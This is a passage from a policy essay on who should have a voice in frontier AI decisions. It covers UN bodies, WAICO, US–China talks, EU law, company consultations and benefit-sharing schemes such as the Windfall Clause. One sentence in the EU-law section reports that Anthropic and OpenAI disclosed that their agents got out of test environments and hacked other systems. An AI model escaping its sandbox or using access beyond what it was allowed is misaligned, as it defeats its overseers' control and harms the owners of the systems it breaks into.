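William Chan, in *The boundary problem of democratising AI in the workplace* (2026), distinguishes contributing to a decision from having an equal say in it. Companies already ask outsiders to test their products, and nobody thinks this makes the testers equal partners. Chan argues that being affected entitles outsiders to modest input, but that employees have a better claim to an equal say because they also share a culture and interests with their colleagues and have to follow the company's orders.

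Chan worries that the campaign to include the public distracts from the weak position of employees who raise ethical concerns. Executives who ignore their staff are unlikely to listen to the public. He therefore favours workplace democracy, in which workers or their representatives hold real power, together with stronger control of technology companies by democratic states. State control is essential, as he recognises, because employees might unanimously put profit before safety, for example if they own shares and could become rich from a launch that endangers everyone else.

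Stehr accepts that workers should have a say, but thinks the usual reasons for this cover other people too. If democracy is supposed to control corporate power, it should include everyone that power affects, such as local communities, customers and people who suffer from a company's pollution. For a large company that affects people worldwide, the electorate would in principle be worldwide. He treats this as an ideal to approach as far as is practical.

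An electorate that large could interfere in matters that don't concern it. Stehr imagines a car company's worldwide voters deciding on the shifts at a factory in Hungary. He replies that people with no interest in the outcome would abstain or vote at random, so they would rarely outvote the workers. But if a million people voted at random, the two sides would typically differ by several hundred votes, which could overturn a 600 to 400 vote among the workers. Stehr accepts that this could happen in small groups, though he thinks it would rarely matter. His better answer is that the worldwide electorate could delegate such decisions to the factory.

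González-Ricoy and Magaña object in *The Demos of the Democratic Firm* that Stehr's principle would also include competitors, who have a lot to lose from a rival's success. For example, people at Google would get a vote on whether OpenAI trains its next model. Stehr acknowledges that applying the principle consistently would mean replacing the market with democratic planning. González-Ricoy and Magaña see this as a reason to reject it, because competition makes companies efficient. They suggest that the principle should cover, at most, people whom a company affects in an *objectionable* way, and losing customers to a better product usually isn't objectionable.

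They also think a company's power over its employees is special. A company that pollutes a river limits what the people downstream can do, but it tells its employees what to do for much of their waking lives. It could not operate as a company without this open-ended authority, so employees need a share in controlling it. The law can deal with harm to outsiders more directly, by forbidding the pollution.

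The labeller's position depends on how the developer organises its work. She may formally work for a contractor while the developer fixes her tasks, deadlines and standards and can end the contract at will. Stehr notes that companies often control suppliers and dependent freelancers as closely as they would their own departments. If the labeller works under such terms, even a principle that includes only people who take orders should give her a say in decisions about her work. It is less clear that this say should extend to Decision A.

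The clerk and the farmer take no orders from the developer, so González-Ricoy and Magaña would protect them through regulation. This works well when the regulator answers to the people at risk. If a steelworks in Ohio poisons its neighbours, they can vote for politicians who will stop it. When the company is in California and the person at risk is in Congo, regulation moves the boundary problem from the company to the American government.

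Customers can sometimes do without a vote because they can leave, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that this gives them real power in a well-functioning market. But nobody can escape the risks of a dangerous model by taking their business elsewhere.

### Three decisions, different electorates

| | A: train a more capable model | B: restrict foreign access | C: spend the tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
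| **All-affected** | Nearly everyone, if the risks are global | People who could use the model, and people it could be used to attack | Nearly everyone whom the money could help |
| **All-subjected** | The company's staff, and perhaps closely controlled contractors | Companies under the order; also foreigners, if barring them counts as coercion | People subject to the host state's laws |
| **Solidarity** | Citizens of the host state | Citizens of the host state | Citizens of the host state |
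| **Proportionality** | Nearly equal votes worldwide, if survival is the main stake | More weight for people who rely on the model or could suffer an attack | Depends on who has a claim to the money |

Outsiders have their strongest claim to a voice in Decision A. If training a model could kill everyone, the farmer is affected by any definition, and she has as much to lose as the voter. If survival is the main stake, proportional voting would give Americans little more than the 4.1% of votes they would have by headcount. The two principles that exclude the farmer do so because she takes no orders from the company and shares no history with Americans. These facts have little to do with the danger, and neither explains why Americans may risk her life without giving her a say.

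Even so, a worldwide majority could choose a risk or a delay that a minority found unacceptable. Abizadeh rejects simple majority voting where a permanent majority can impose its will without giving reasons.

Fewer people are entitled to take part in Decision B, and they are harder to identify. The clerk has a lot at stake if she relies on the model, and so does a hospital that hackers could use it to attack, whether in Dhaka or Ohio. The farmer has little at stake unless her clinic is a possible target. An emergency may explain why officials did not consult these people at the start, but it does not justify excluding outsiders when the government decides whether to renew the restriction.

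Decision C is the hardest case for the all-affected principle, because almost anyone could benefit from American tax revenue. If everyone in the world had a vote on it, the 96% who aren't American could vote to take all the money. Tripling the weight of each American's vote would hardly help, since non-Americans would still hold 88.5% of the vote. Most people would find this absurd, but an American majority that keeps all the money is also voting in its own favour.

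Brighouse and Fleurbaey deal with this by measuring stakes according to a theory of justice. For a statist, an outsider who already has the minimum has no just claim to American revenue, and so no stake that should count. For a cosmopolitan who thinks the worst-off people in the world have first claim on the money, the farmer's stake may be larger than the voter's. Under Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle, then, deciding who should have a say over the revenue requires first deciding who has a claim to a share of it. Decision A depends less on that dispute, because both sides agree that the farmer has a claim not to be killed.

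## Ways of giving outsiders a voice, and what they have achieved

On September 23, 2026, the Congolese foreign minister, Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, told the UN Security Council that developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also took part in the session, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). A minister from the farmer's country was in the same room as two of the people who decide whether to train a more capable model (Decision A), but nothing she said obliged them to act.

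### From being informed to holding a veto

The table ranks six forms of voice from weakest to strongest. The example in every row is American officials deciding whether to renew an order like the one of June 12, which cut the clerk in Dhaka off from two models.

| Form of voice | What the clerk would have |
|---|---|
| **Being informed** | Officials publish the order and their reasons |
| **Being consulted** | She can comment before they decide, but they may ignore her |
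| **Being able to contest** | She can take the order to an independent body that can make officials reconsider |
| **Being represented** | Someone who speaks for her takes part in the decision |
| **Voting** | She or her representative helps to determine the result |
| **Holding a veto** | Officials can't renew the order without her agreement or her representative's |

The ranking assumes everything else is equal, but one vote among eight billion might do less for the clerk than a right of appeal. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, defend the right to contest because it gives people in power a reason to respond and helps people a consultation left out. They think it requires groups that can organise, a separation of powers, and information from independent sources, but in June the clerk could not even read the order.

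A voice also matters only as much as the decisions it covers. A veto over the wording of a UN declaration would help the farmer less than a serious consultation on whether to train a dangerous model.

### The UN's panel and its Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, who serve independently of any government or company, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises the panel's first report. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. The panel attributed the gap between countries to differences in their capacity to influence how AI develops,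 as well as in their access to it.

The panel's co-chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise its evidence. The panel therefore gives outsiders only information. This is still useful to a government with no AI evaluators of its own, although people outside the leading companies see little of how those companies manage risk beyond what the companies publish.

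The other body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. Every UN government had an equal seat. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries, so roughly 30 governments did not attend. Egriselda López of El Salvador, a co-chair, said many states were "eager to finally have a say" (United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*).

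Outsiders had a say at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but the forum makes no rules. Its mandate, which Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* (2026) quotes, is to discuss cooperation and share good practice. The co-chairs later published a non-binding summary. The United States sent an adviser from the White House science office. The UN General Assembly has so far provided for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

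Governments also disagreed about what the rules should protect. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) found that the EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights in their statements, while the Group of 77 (a large bloc of developing countries) and China did not. It argues that universal access to AI is the subject most likely to produce commitments. If that is right, the Dialogue may do more for outsiders' claims to a share of AI's benefits than for their claims to a say.

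### What outsiders asked for in New York

Four years ago, only five delegations mentioned AI in the General Assembly's annual debate. In September 2026, 128 did, according to the Bangladeshi foreign minister, who chaired the debate. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects the positions of 11 governments.

Some wanted to help make the rules. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that AI will affect every state, so every state should have the opportunity to shape the rules. This is the all-affected principle applied to governments. Türkiye's president called for a UN convention. South Africa's foreign minister wanted Africa to help set the rules, and linked this to the minerals the continent supplies. Bangladesh's prime minister asked mainly for a share of the benefits, through technology transfer, training and affordable access.

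Few of the 11 put protection first. Nigeria's vice-president said his country would not "surrender our technological future to paranoia", and Argentina's president opposed regulating AI in advance. Pakistan took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI but warned that slowing it could become a form of gatekeeping. One delegate could hardly speak for both the outsiders who want faster access and those who want a pause, though the two groups may have equally good claims to a voice.

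The Assembly gives each state one vote. Barbados has about 280,000 people and India more than 1.4 billion, so each Barbadian's share of a vote is about 5,000 times each Indian's. Some other bodies weight votes. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* gives the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank as examples, and notes that developing countries campaigned against weighted voting in the 1960s and 1970s. Both institutions weight votes largely by money. That method would favour host states, while weighting by population would favour India and China.

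This choice matters little for frontier AI at present, because the Assembly's resolutions on it are not binding. The Security Council can bind states, but the two main host states, the United States and China, are permanent members and can each veto its decisions. President Trump told the Assembly in September that warnings about AI were vastly overblown.

### New and rival institutions

The official proposal closest to Decision A is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland and Norway launched on September 21. Its signatories want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They also want UN governments to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

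Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed the call at its launch. Kenya's president signed, so the labeller's government took part, but the leaders of Bangladesh and Congo did not. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain and France were also missing from the list. The call is not binding and does not set the thresholds. Even if governments created the institution, the farmer's government could object to a dangerous model at a meeting of states but could not stop it.

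The two initiators differ on how to create such an institution. The Finnish president would prefer something like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN, but is open to other options. The Norwegian prime minister hopes the G7 and G20 will take up the subject because he finds them more focused than the UN, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. Those groups might act faster, but Bangladesh belongs to neither, and Congo's only link to the G20 is the African Union's seat.

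China has set up its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement for it in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. By November it had 38 founding members, and China became the first of them to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

On paper, WAICO gives outsiders' governments more of a say than the Global Dialogue does, because they can vote. The international lawyer Magliveras (2026) explains that its Council must try to reach consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. At least two-thirds of all members must attend. If all 38 countries join, a session needs 26 of them, and if only 26 vote, 18 could overrule China and the other seven.

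But China says WAICO will concentrate on practical partnerships and on building capacity in poorer countries. Even if other members outvoted China on a training programme, that would not change which AI models Chinese companies develop. The agreement creates only a Council and a Secretariat, so members have no separate body to appeal to. Speakers at a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues called WAICO more an exercise in optics than a source of clear commitments. They also said few African countries were involved, although AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) counts 10 among the original 29.

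The United States leads Pax Silica, a group that aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Its founding declaration is not binding. Tanner and colleagues report that many signatories want reassurance that they will keep access to American models after the June order. They are right to worry, because joining gave them no say over such orders.

### The two main host states alone

An agreement between the United States and China could change more than any of these institutions can, because the two countries have about 90% of the computing power that the UN panel measured. Trump and Xi Jinping met in September, and Washington then announced a US-China dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They discussed AI again in November. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree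 on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but that no written statement after the talks included this.

Outsiders have none of the six forms of voice in these talks and cannot read what the two sides agreed. The talks may still protect them, because if the two governments prevented a reckless race, the farmer would gain as much safety as the American voter. But the two governments could also agree to keep the most capable models for themselves, and nobody in the talks would have a reason to object on behalf of the clerk.

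### The power of a large market

Most EU countries host no frontier developer, so most Europeans are outsiders too. They have far more influence than Bangladeshis because companies that want to sell in Europe must obey European law. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026).

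The Commission may soon use them. In December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research of this kind. If they are right, Europeans have a strong voice in what companies may sell to them but a much weaker one in Decision A. European law gives them no say in Decision B, whether to restrict foreign access, because it does not bind the US Commerce Department.

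Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, thinks existing law is a better tool than the Finnish and Norwegian proposal. He argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years to negotiate, while the EU and the US government could hold developers liable now. Holding them liable depends on political will, and the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems by 16 months.

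Bangladesh could copy the European law word for word but would have trouble enforcing it. If it barred a model that failed its tests, the developer would lose few sales, and the clerk would lose her tool. A government's power over developers depends on how much its country's customers spend, not on how many people a model affects. Bangladeshis might benefit if companies applied European rules everywhere, or if their own government borrowed them, as many governments did with the EU's data protection law. That would protect them better without giving them more of a voice, since European officials answer to Europeans.

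Countries can also try to become host states. Uppsala University (2026) describes a proposal for mid-sized economies to pool computing power, energy, talent and data and jointly develop competitive frontier models. Their citizens' governments would then have power over a developer. Congo has little to contribute besides minerals and perhaps hydropower, so its farmers would probably remain outsiders.

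### Whether a government speaks for its people

All these channels rely on governments to speak for people, and some of those governments are undemocratic. WAICO's original signatories include Belarus, Cuba and Laos. The foreign ministers of Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, where people cannot vote their rulers out, signed the Finnish and Norwegian call.

A representative normally gets her authority from people who can replace her, so a ruler whom nobody can replace lacks that authority, however many people he governs. But excluding governments like his would punish their people, who are just as exposed to AI's risks as people in democracies and would lose the only official who might mention their interests.

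How far to trust an undemocratic government depends on what it asks for. An engineered disease threatens a dictator as well as his subjects, so he has good reason to ask for protection from it. If he asks for surveillance technology, or for money that his ministers will control, his interests may conflict with his subjects'. Democracies call for the same caution to a lesser degree, since an elected government may also neglect poor farmers in a distant province.

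Organisations and individuals sent more than 1,500 written submissions to the consultations before the Geneva meeting. Governments were the only group that put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This is a little evidence that governments may care less about safety than their people do, but the other groups included companies, academics and campaigners, whom the public did not elect.

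### Asking people directly

Companies have tried to find out what people want without going through governments. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans, and no one from other countries, proposed rules for an AI model and voted on them, and Anthropic trained a model on the results. That model gave less biased answers in some areas than one trained on the company's own rules, according to Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. Anthropic later added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models.

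OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) included some outsiders among more than 1,000 people around the world, who judged a model's answers to questions on which people's values differ. OpenAI then compared their judgements with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The participants largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI made some changes where they did not. The company chose the questions and decided which changes to accept.

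Other exercises have reached more people or more countries. In 2022 Meta organised online discussions about harassment in virtual reality among nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries. Anthropic later used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries about their uses of AI and their hopes for it. The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues are repeated online surveys, each of about 1,000 people across dozens of countries.

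A sample can cover many countries and still leave out most kinds of people in them. Interviews with Claude users exclude the clerk if her employer uses another model, and online surveys exclude the farmer and the 2.2 billion other people who are offline.

These exercises mostly concerned how products should behave, not whether to train the next model or who may use it. Cohen and Suzor note that companies tend to consult the public on narrow questions and keep the right to decide which recommendations are feasible. Companies can also choose to stop consulting the public. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, written by a small internal team with input from the model and a few outside experts.

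### A global citizens' assembly

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist, wants companies and governments to consult the whole world in three stages. AI companies would first use their chatbots, which reach around a billion people a month, to ask people what they want from AI and what it should never do. Thousands of people would then discuss the results online. Local and national citizens' assemblies would follow, and a global assembly would approve, amend or replace the earlier drafts. No court could enforce the resulting "constitution", but she hopes it would gain influence gradually, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did.

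The first stage would be quick but skewed. It would miss everyone who is offline and rely on AI models to summarise the answers. Landemore cites The Economist, which compared 25 models with people in 88 countries and found some models more secular or more individualistic than any society. She replies that early democratic constitutions also excluded most people and later generations corrected this. Later generations may not be able to do so with frontier AI, because a catastrophe could come before the slower stages finish.

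Citizens' assemblies usually choose their members by lottery, which would help people like the farmer. If organisers drew 1,000 people at random from the world's population, about 40 would be Americans and about 270 would have no internet access. A farmer chosen this way would not be accountable to other farmers, but she would probably understand their lives better than a minister or an AI executive does. Governments and companies would still decide whether to act on the assembly's conclusions, and Landemore asks governments to commit in advance to doing so.

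| Channel | Who takes part | Outsiders' strongest form of voice | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UN scientific panel** | 40 independent experts | Being informed | What governments know |
| **Global Dialogue** | Most governments, with companies and campaigners | Being represented in a discussion | Nothing directly |
| **WAICO** | Governments that join | Voting | WAICO's own projects |
| **US–China talks** | The two main host states | None | Potentially most frontier training |
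| **EU law** | Europeans, through the governments and parliament they elect | Voting | What companies may sell in Europe |
| **Company consultations** | People whom the company selects | Being consulted | How a model behaves |
| **Global citizens' assembly (proposed)** | People chosen by lottery | Being consulted, unless governments commit to act | Depends on that commitment |

Apart from Europeans, outsiders have the most formal power where there is the least to decide about frontier AI.

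### Speed, show and power

Including everyone takes time. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, called getting 193 states to agree "almost impossible". Small groups can agree faster, and only a few states host the companies that create most of the risk. Rules made by small groups can also spread later. The OECD and the G20 first discussed a global minimum tax among themselves, and more than 130 countries eventually joined the plan.

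Baerbock answered that coalitions of willing states can act before everyone agrees. Adan argues in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* that wider inclusion also makes rules more effective. AI capabilities spread, so rules will later need the cooperation of countries that have no frontier developers today. A single country that lets someone publish a dangerous biological design tool could defeat everyone else's precautions. Excluded countries may also refuse to join later out of mistrust. Adan thinks such mistrust helped sink two agreements led by rich countries, one on investment and one on counterfeit goods.

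This is a strong argument for including any state whose cooperation the rules will need. It is weaker when applied to Decision A today, because two governments and a few companies could limit frontier training without help from Congo. It also makes a person's voice depend on how useful her government is to others. Adan's separate ethical argument, that people should have a say in rules that will affect them deeply, applies to the farmer whether or not anyone needs her government's help.

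Another objection is that inclusion can be for show, making decisions look legitimate without changing them. In July 2026 the UN's telecommunications agency launched an AI commission that brings together leaders of countries such as Rwanda, Nigeria and Togo with executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Anthropic. Critics complained in an open letter that it had no members from civil society or universities. Inclusion is more likely to be genuine if the organisers promise beforehand to act on the results or explain publicly why they will not, and if participants can add their own questions. A right to contest the outcome would help enforce that promise.

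Chan and colleagues warn that more people can be included without gaining any power. They cite a 2020 study of four large American technology companies, which had 68% of their AI labs outside the United States but 68% of their AI staff inside it. Staff at a new office in Nairobi have little influence if managers in California make the strategic decisions. Chan and colleagues want local people in senior management, and they want poorer countries to build their own AI industries with state investment and limits on foreign companies, much as South Korea did with electronics. Such industries could eventually give those countries bargaining power, but building them would take many years and could fail where money and skills are short.

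Technical standards may offer a quicker route. In 2025 the same UN agency adopted what its backers call the first international standard for benchmarking the large models that many AI products rely on. People who write such tests help decide what counts as safe, and governments and customers may come to rely on their definitions. A state-backed Chinese institute is leading the work on a testing system, and the chair of one study group attributes China's influence to planning and organisation. Bangladesh could send engineers too, but it would have to spare them for years of committee work or find someone else to pay for their time.

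## Ways of sharing benefits with outsiders, and the conditions attached

Companies and host states could give outsiders part of AI's benefits without giving them any say over AI. *Benefit sharing* means deliberate efforts to extend AI's economic and social benefits across borders. A company shares benefits if it cuts its subscription price for poorer countries, but selling subscriptions in Dhaka at its usual price is just trade.

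### What companies and governments could share

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, describe three things that companies and governments could share:

- *Development resources* are what people need to build or adapt AI systems, such as computing power, data, trained staff and knowledge of training methods.
- *Access* means the use of finished systems, whether through an app, through a connection that lets programmers build a model into their own software, or by downloading the model itself.
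- *Money* could come from company profits, from taxes, or from dividends on shares in AI companies.

Each way of sharing benefits would reach different people. Subsidised computing power would help a software firm in Nairobi long before it helped the labeller. Cheaper access would help the clerk in Dhaka at once. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus account cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of average income in the poorest countries. Netflix and Microsoft already charge less there. Even free access would not help the farmer in eastern Congo, but money would. One study of sub-Saharan Africa found that 47% of city dwellers were online, but only 12% of people in the countryside.

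Dennis and colleagues also distinguish three motives for sharing benefits. Some people want AI to speed up growth in poorer countries. Others want *technological self-determination*, a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology to suit its own people without undue outside control. Host states may also have a strategic interest in sharing, because it can win them allies, customers and support for their safety rules.

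The motive affects what a giver will want to share. Money suits a giver that wants to promote growth, since recipients can spend it on whatever they need most, while development resources suit one that wants to promote self-determination. A host state that wants influence has reason to prefer access, which it can withdraw, and to favour countries that can offer something in return. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, compare this kind of sharing to foreign aid used as soft power, and suggest that India could demand better terms because AI companies want its huge market. Congo's prime minister seemed to have a similar idea in September 2026, when she linked AI infrastructure to her country's cobalt, as Jahangir and Hendrix report.

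### Why sharing may do little, or do harm

Dennis and colleagues see five challenges to sharing benefits. One is that sharing may be redundant, because markets are already spreading AI. People in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's Llama 2 models by the time they wrote, and prices were falling quickly. This is a good objection to subsidising the clerk, who may soon have a cheap model that does everything she needs, but a poor one to helping the farmer, because no company expects to profit from wiring her village.

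Sharing may also be politically impossible. The UN has long asked rich countries to give 0.7% of their national income in aid, but in 2023 only five of 31 donor countries exceeded that target. Legislators who miss this modest target seem unlikely to vote for much larger transfers just because the money came from AI. Even a generous programme can fail if it supplies only part of what recipients need, such as processors for a university with unreliable electricity.

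Sharing can add risk, but almost all of that risk comes from sharing capable models and the means to build them. A powerful model may help terrorists as well as doctors, and computing power may help a reckless developer join the race to build advanced AI. Sharing cash or power lines carries much less risk, and some sharing makes everyone safer. The United States gives satellite-tracking data even to China, because a collision in orbit would endanger both countries' satellites.

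Host states also have goals that compete with sharing. They already restrict exports of advanced chips, and Dennis and colleagues expect sharing to be most contentious when AI is most strategically important. A promise to share future benefits may therefore be least reliable when those benefits are largest.

Finally, a host state can use benefits as leverage. Dennis and colleagues describe a state that imposes new controls on a technology that companies would otherwise have sold abroad, then offers to relax them in return for concessions. A host state can also let a country grow dependent on its models, then threaten to withdraw them. In September 2025 Pakistan's defence minister warned the UN Security Council that AI "must not become a tool of coercion", according to Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter*. After the June order cut foreigners off from two American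 models, Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, called it a "massive wake-up call" for anyone who had hoped nobody would use such leverage, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*.

The same benefit is unlikely to have serious problems with both redundancy and leverage. If the clerk can download an equally good model for free, nobody gains much power over her by threatening to cut off the paid one.

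### The Windfall Clause

The best-known proposal for sharing money is a contract that AI companies would sign before they became enormously profitable. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) suggested that signatories promise to donate part of any extremely large profits for the benefit of humanity. The donation would depend on a company's profits as a share of *gross world product*, the value of everything the world produces in a year. As with income tax, each rate would apply only to the profits within its band.

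| Profits as a share of gross world product | Part of the profits in this band that the company donates |
|---|---|
| **Up to 0.1%** | Nothing |
| **0.1% to 1%** | 1% |
| **1% to 10%** | 20% |
| **Above 10%** | 50% |

In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, a company earns $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It donates nothing from the first $268 billion. It then donates 1% of the profit between $268 billion and $2.68 trillion, which is about $24 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion. Its donations total about $488 billion.

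The promise has a low expected cost when a company makes it, because such profits are unlikely. If a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning this much by 2060 and would then owe $488 billion every year, the expected cost in 2019 was about $650 million. By comparison, the most generous corporate donor of 2015 gave $414 million that year. (All sums are in 2010 dollars.) O'Keefe and colleagues use this low expected cost to argue that signing would be lawful in the United States, where courts judge a company's decision by what it could expect at the time.

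The high threshold limits what outsiders receive. If gross world product is $120 trillion, a company owes nothing on its first $120 billion of profit and must earn about $1.4 trillion in a year before it owes $50 billion. The clause also applies to each company separately, so one company that earns $1.1 trillion owes $9.8 billion, while ten companies that earn $110 billion each owe nothing on the same total. The clause is therefore insurance against one company becoming extremely rich, and does little if several rich companies all belong to the same two countries.

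Governments could tax the profits instead. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that this might be better overall, but argue that a clause needs the agreement of only a few companies and can send money abroad, which most taxes don't. Their argument is strong in the case of the farmer, who has no vote on American taxes. They also admit that companies might evade the clause through loopholes or accounting tricks. A company can also abandon a structure it created. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to its nonprofit parent. It later dropped the cap, which had made the company less attractive to investors.

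Some people hope that sharing profits would also make AI safer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence. If the winner takes everything, each rival has reason to deploy too early, but splitting the prize equally removes that incentive and lets each wait until testing makes the system safer. The paper suggests a windfall clause as a way to split the prize. But the model divides the prize among the racers, whereas O'Keefe and colleagues' clause pays humanity in general. A payment to the farmer would help her, but a company that expects to lose the race would still lose nearly everything. The safety argument therefore supports a deal between OpenAI and its competitors, or between the United States and China, more than it supports a payment to people outside the race.

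Owning shares might be more reliable than waiting for donations. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) discusses *universal basic capital*, which gives the public broad ownership of AI companies. In one version, large companies must transfer part of their stock to a public fund in which everyone holds an equal stake. The fund would gain whether there were one giant company or ten moderately rich ones. But a national fund would normally pay only that nation's people. Companies might also move abroad to avoid contributing, so one proposal bases each company's contribution on its sales within the country. If Bangladesh copied that scheme, its fund would depend on how much Bangladeshis spend on AI, which is far less than Americans spend. Dennis and colleagues mention an international version, in which a group of governments would buy shares along the AI supply chain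 and distribute the dividends across borders.

### What the sums come to per person

In February 2026 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed a $3 billion global AI fund to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. According to Anews' *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations* (2026), he said this was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, which is true of companies that take in more than $300 billion a year. Congo's prime minister backed a fund of this kind in September, when it was still a proposal.

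The following illustrative calculations divide the UN fund, a payout of $50 billion a year, and O'Keefe and colleagues' $488 billion first among today's 8.2 billion people, and then among the poorest tenth.

| | Everyone (8.2 billion people) | The poorest tenth (820 million people) |
|---|---|---|
| **UN fund, $3 billion** | 37 cents | $3.66 |
| **Yearly payout of $50 billion** | $6 | $61 |
| **Windfall example, $488 billion** | $60 | $595 |

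If the farmer lives on $1 a day, $6 is less than a week's income and $61 is two months'. The choice of recipients therefore matters as much to her as a tenfold increase in the fund. Someone who thinks all people have an equal claim to AI's benefits would send $6 to everyone, including the American voter, who would hardly notice it. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off would send $61 to the farmer and nothing to the clerk, who has an office job.

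Guterres does not propose to distribute the fund as cash, which would be pointless at 37 cents a person. Split among 100 countries, it would come to $30 million each. That would not make any country a host state, since Google spent an estimated $191 million on computing power to train a single model, Gemini Ultra. It might pay for a modest computing centre or for training several thousand people, though those people may then leave. In 2022, only about a fifth of the AI researchers India had trained were still working there.

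Economic growth could be worth much more than any of these payouts. The International Monetary Fund said in July that AI could, under the right circumstances, make sub-Saharan Africa's economy about 4% larger over the next decade, according to The Straits Times. A proportional gain for someone with an income of $2,000 a year would be $80 a year. But people don't benefit equally from growth, and a farmer without electricity may get nothing from it.

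### Benefits as a reward for joining

Host states could also use benefits to build a safety agreement. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the United States might do this, describes Cullen O'Keefe's proposal "Chips for Peace", in which a coalition of states, probably led by the United States, would regulate AI at home and agree not to spread its most harmful capabilities. Members would share benefits with one another, partly to compensate for the burden of regulation.

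Other proposals add penalties for staying out. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review one by Robert Trager and colleagues, in which an international body would certify states that enforce its standards. To stay certified, a state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. Scholefield and colleagues consider benefit sharing and trade the two most promising incentives, ahead of a joint research laboratory.

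A host state can limit what it shares by offering members a model one to three generations behind its best, running it slowly, monitoring how they use it, and keeping the power to switch it off. *Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes this kind of *benefit-sharing* from *power-sharing*, which changes the balance between giver and recipient. Unmonitored use of the best models would be power-sharing, as would a real vote on whether to train the next one. The essay argues that a state like China might accept only power-sharing if asked to halt its own development.

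Smaller states will probably get benefits that the giver can take back. The essay suggests ways to make promises more credible, including ratified treaties, outside inspectors, and valuable assets that a party forfeits if it breaks its word. But it warns that a state with a decisive lead in AI could break almost any promise with few consequences. Bangladesh should therefore prefer benefits it can keep, such as power stations, trained engineers and downloaded models, even if they are worth somewhat less today than a subscription to a better model.

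### Offers and threats

Whether a conditional benefit is a fair offer depends on what the recipient could already claim. Robert Nozick illustrated the difficulty with a slave whose owner beats him every day and proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what the owner ought to do, which is never to beat him.

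Suppose that joining a safety coalition would cost Bangladesh $100 million a year in inspectors and lost business, and that Bangladeshis already get $200 million a year of value from American models bought on the open market. The table shows how much Bangladesh would gain or lose under three possible deals, in millions of dollars a year relative to today.

| | If Bangladesh joins | If it stays out | What it could already claim |
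|---|---|---|---|
| **Members get new benefits worth $150 million** | +50 | 0 | 0 |
| **No new benefits, but non-members lose the models they buy** | −100 | −200 | 0 |
| **Members get $150 million that Americans already ought to share** | +50 | 0 | +150 |

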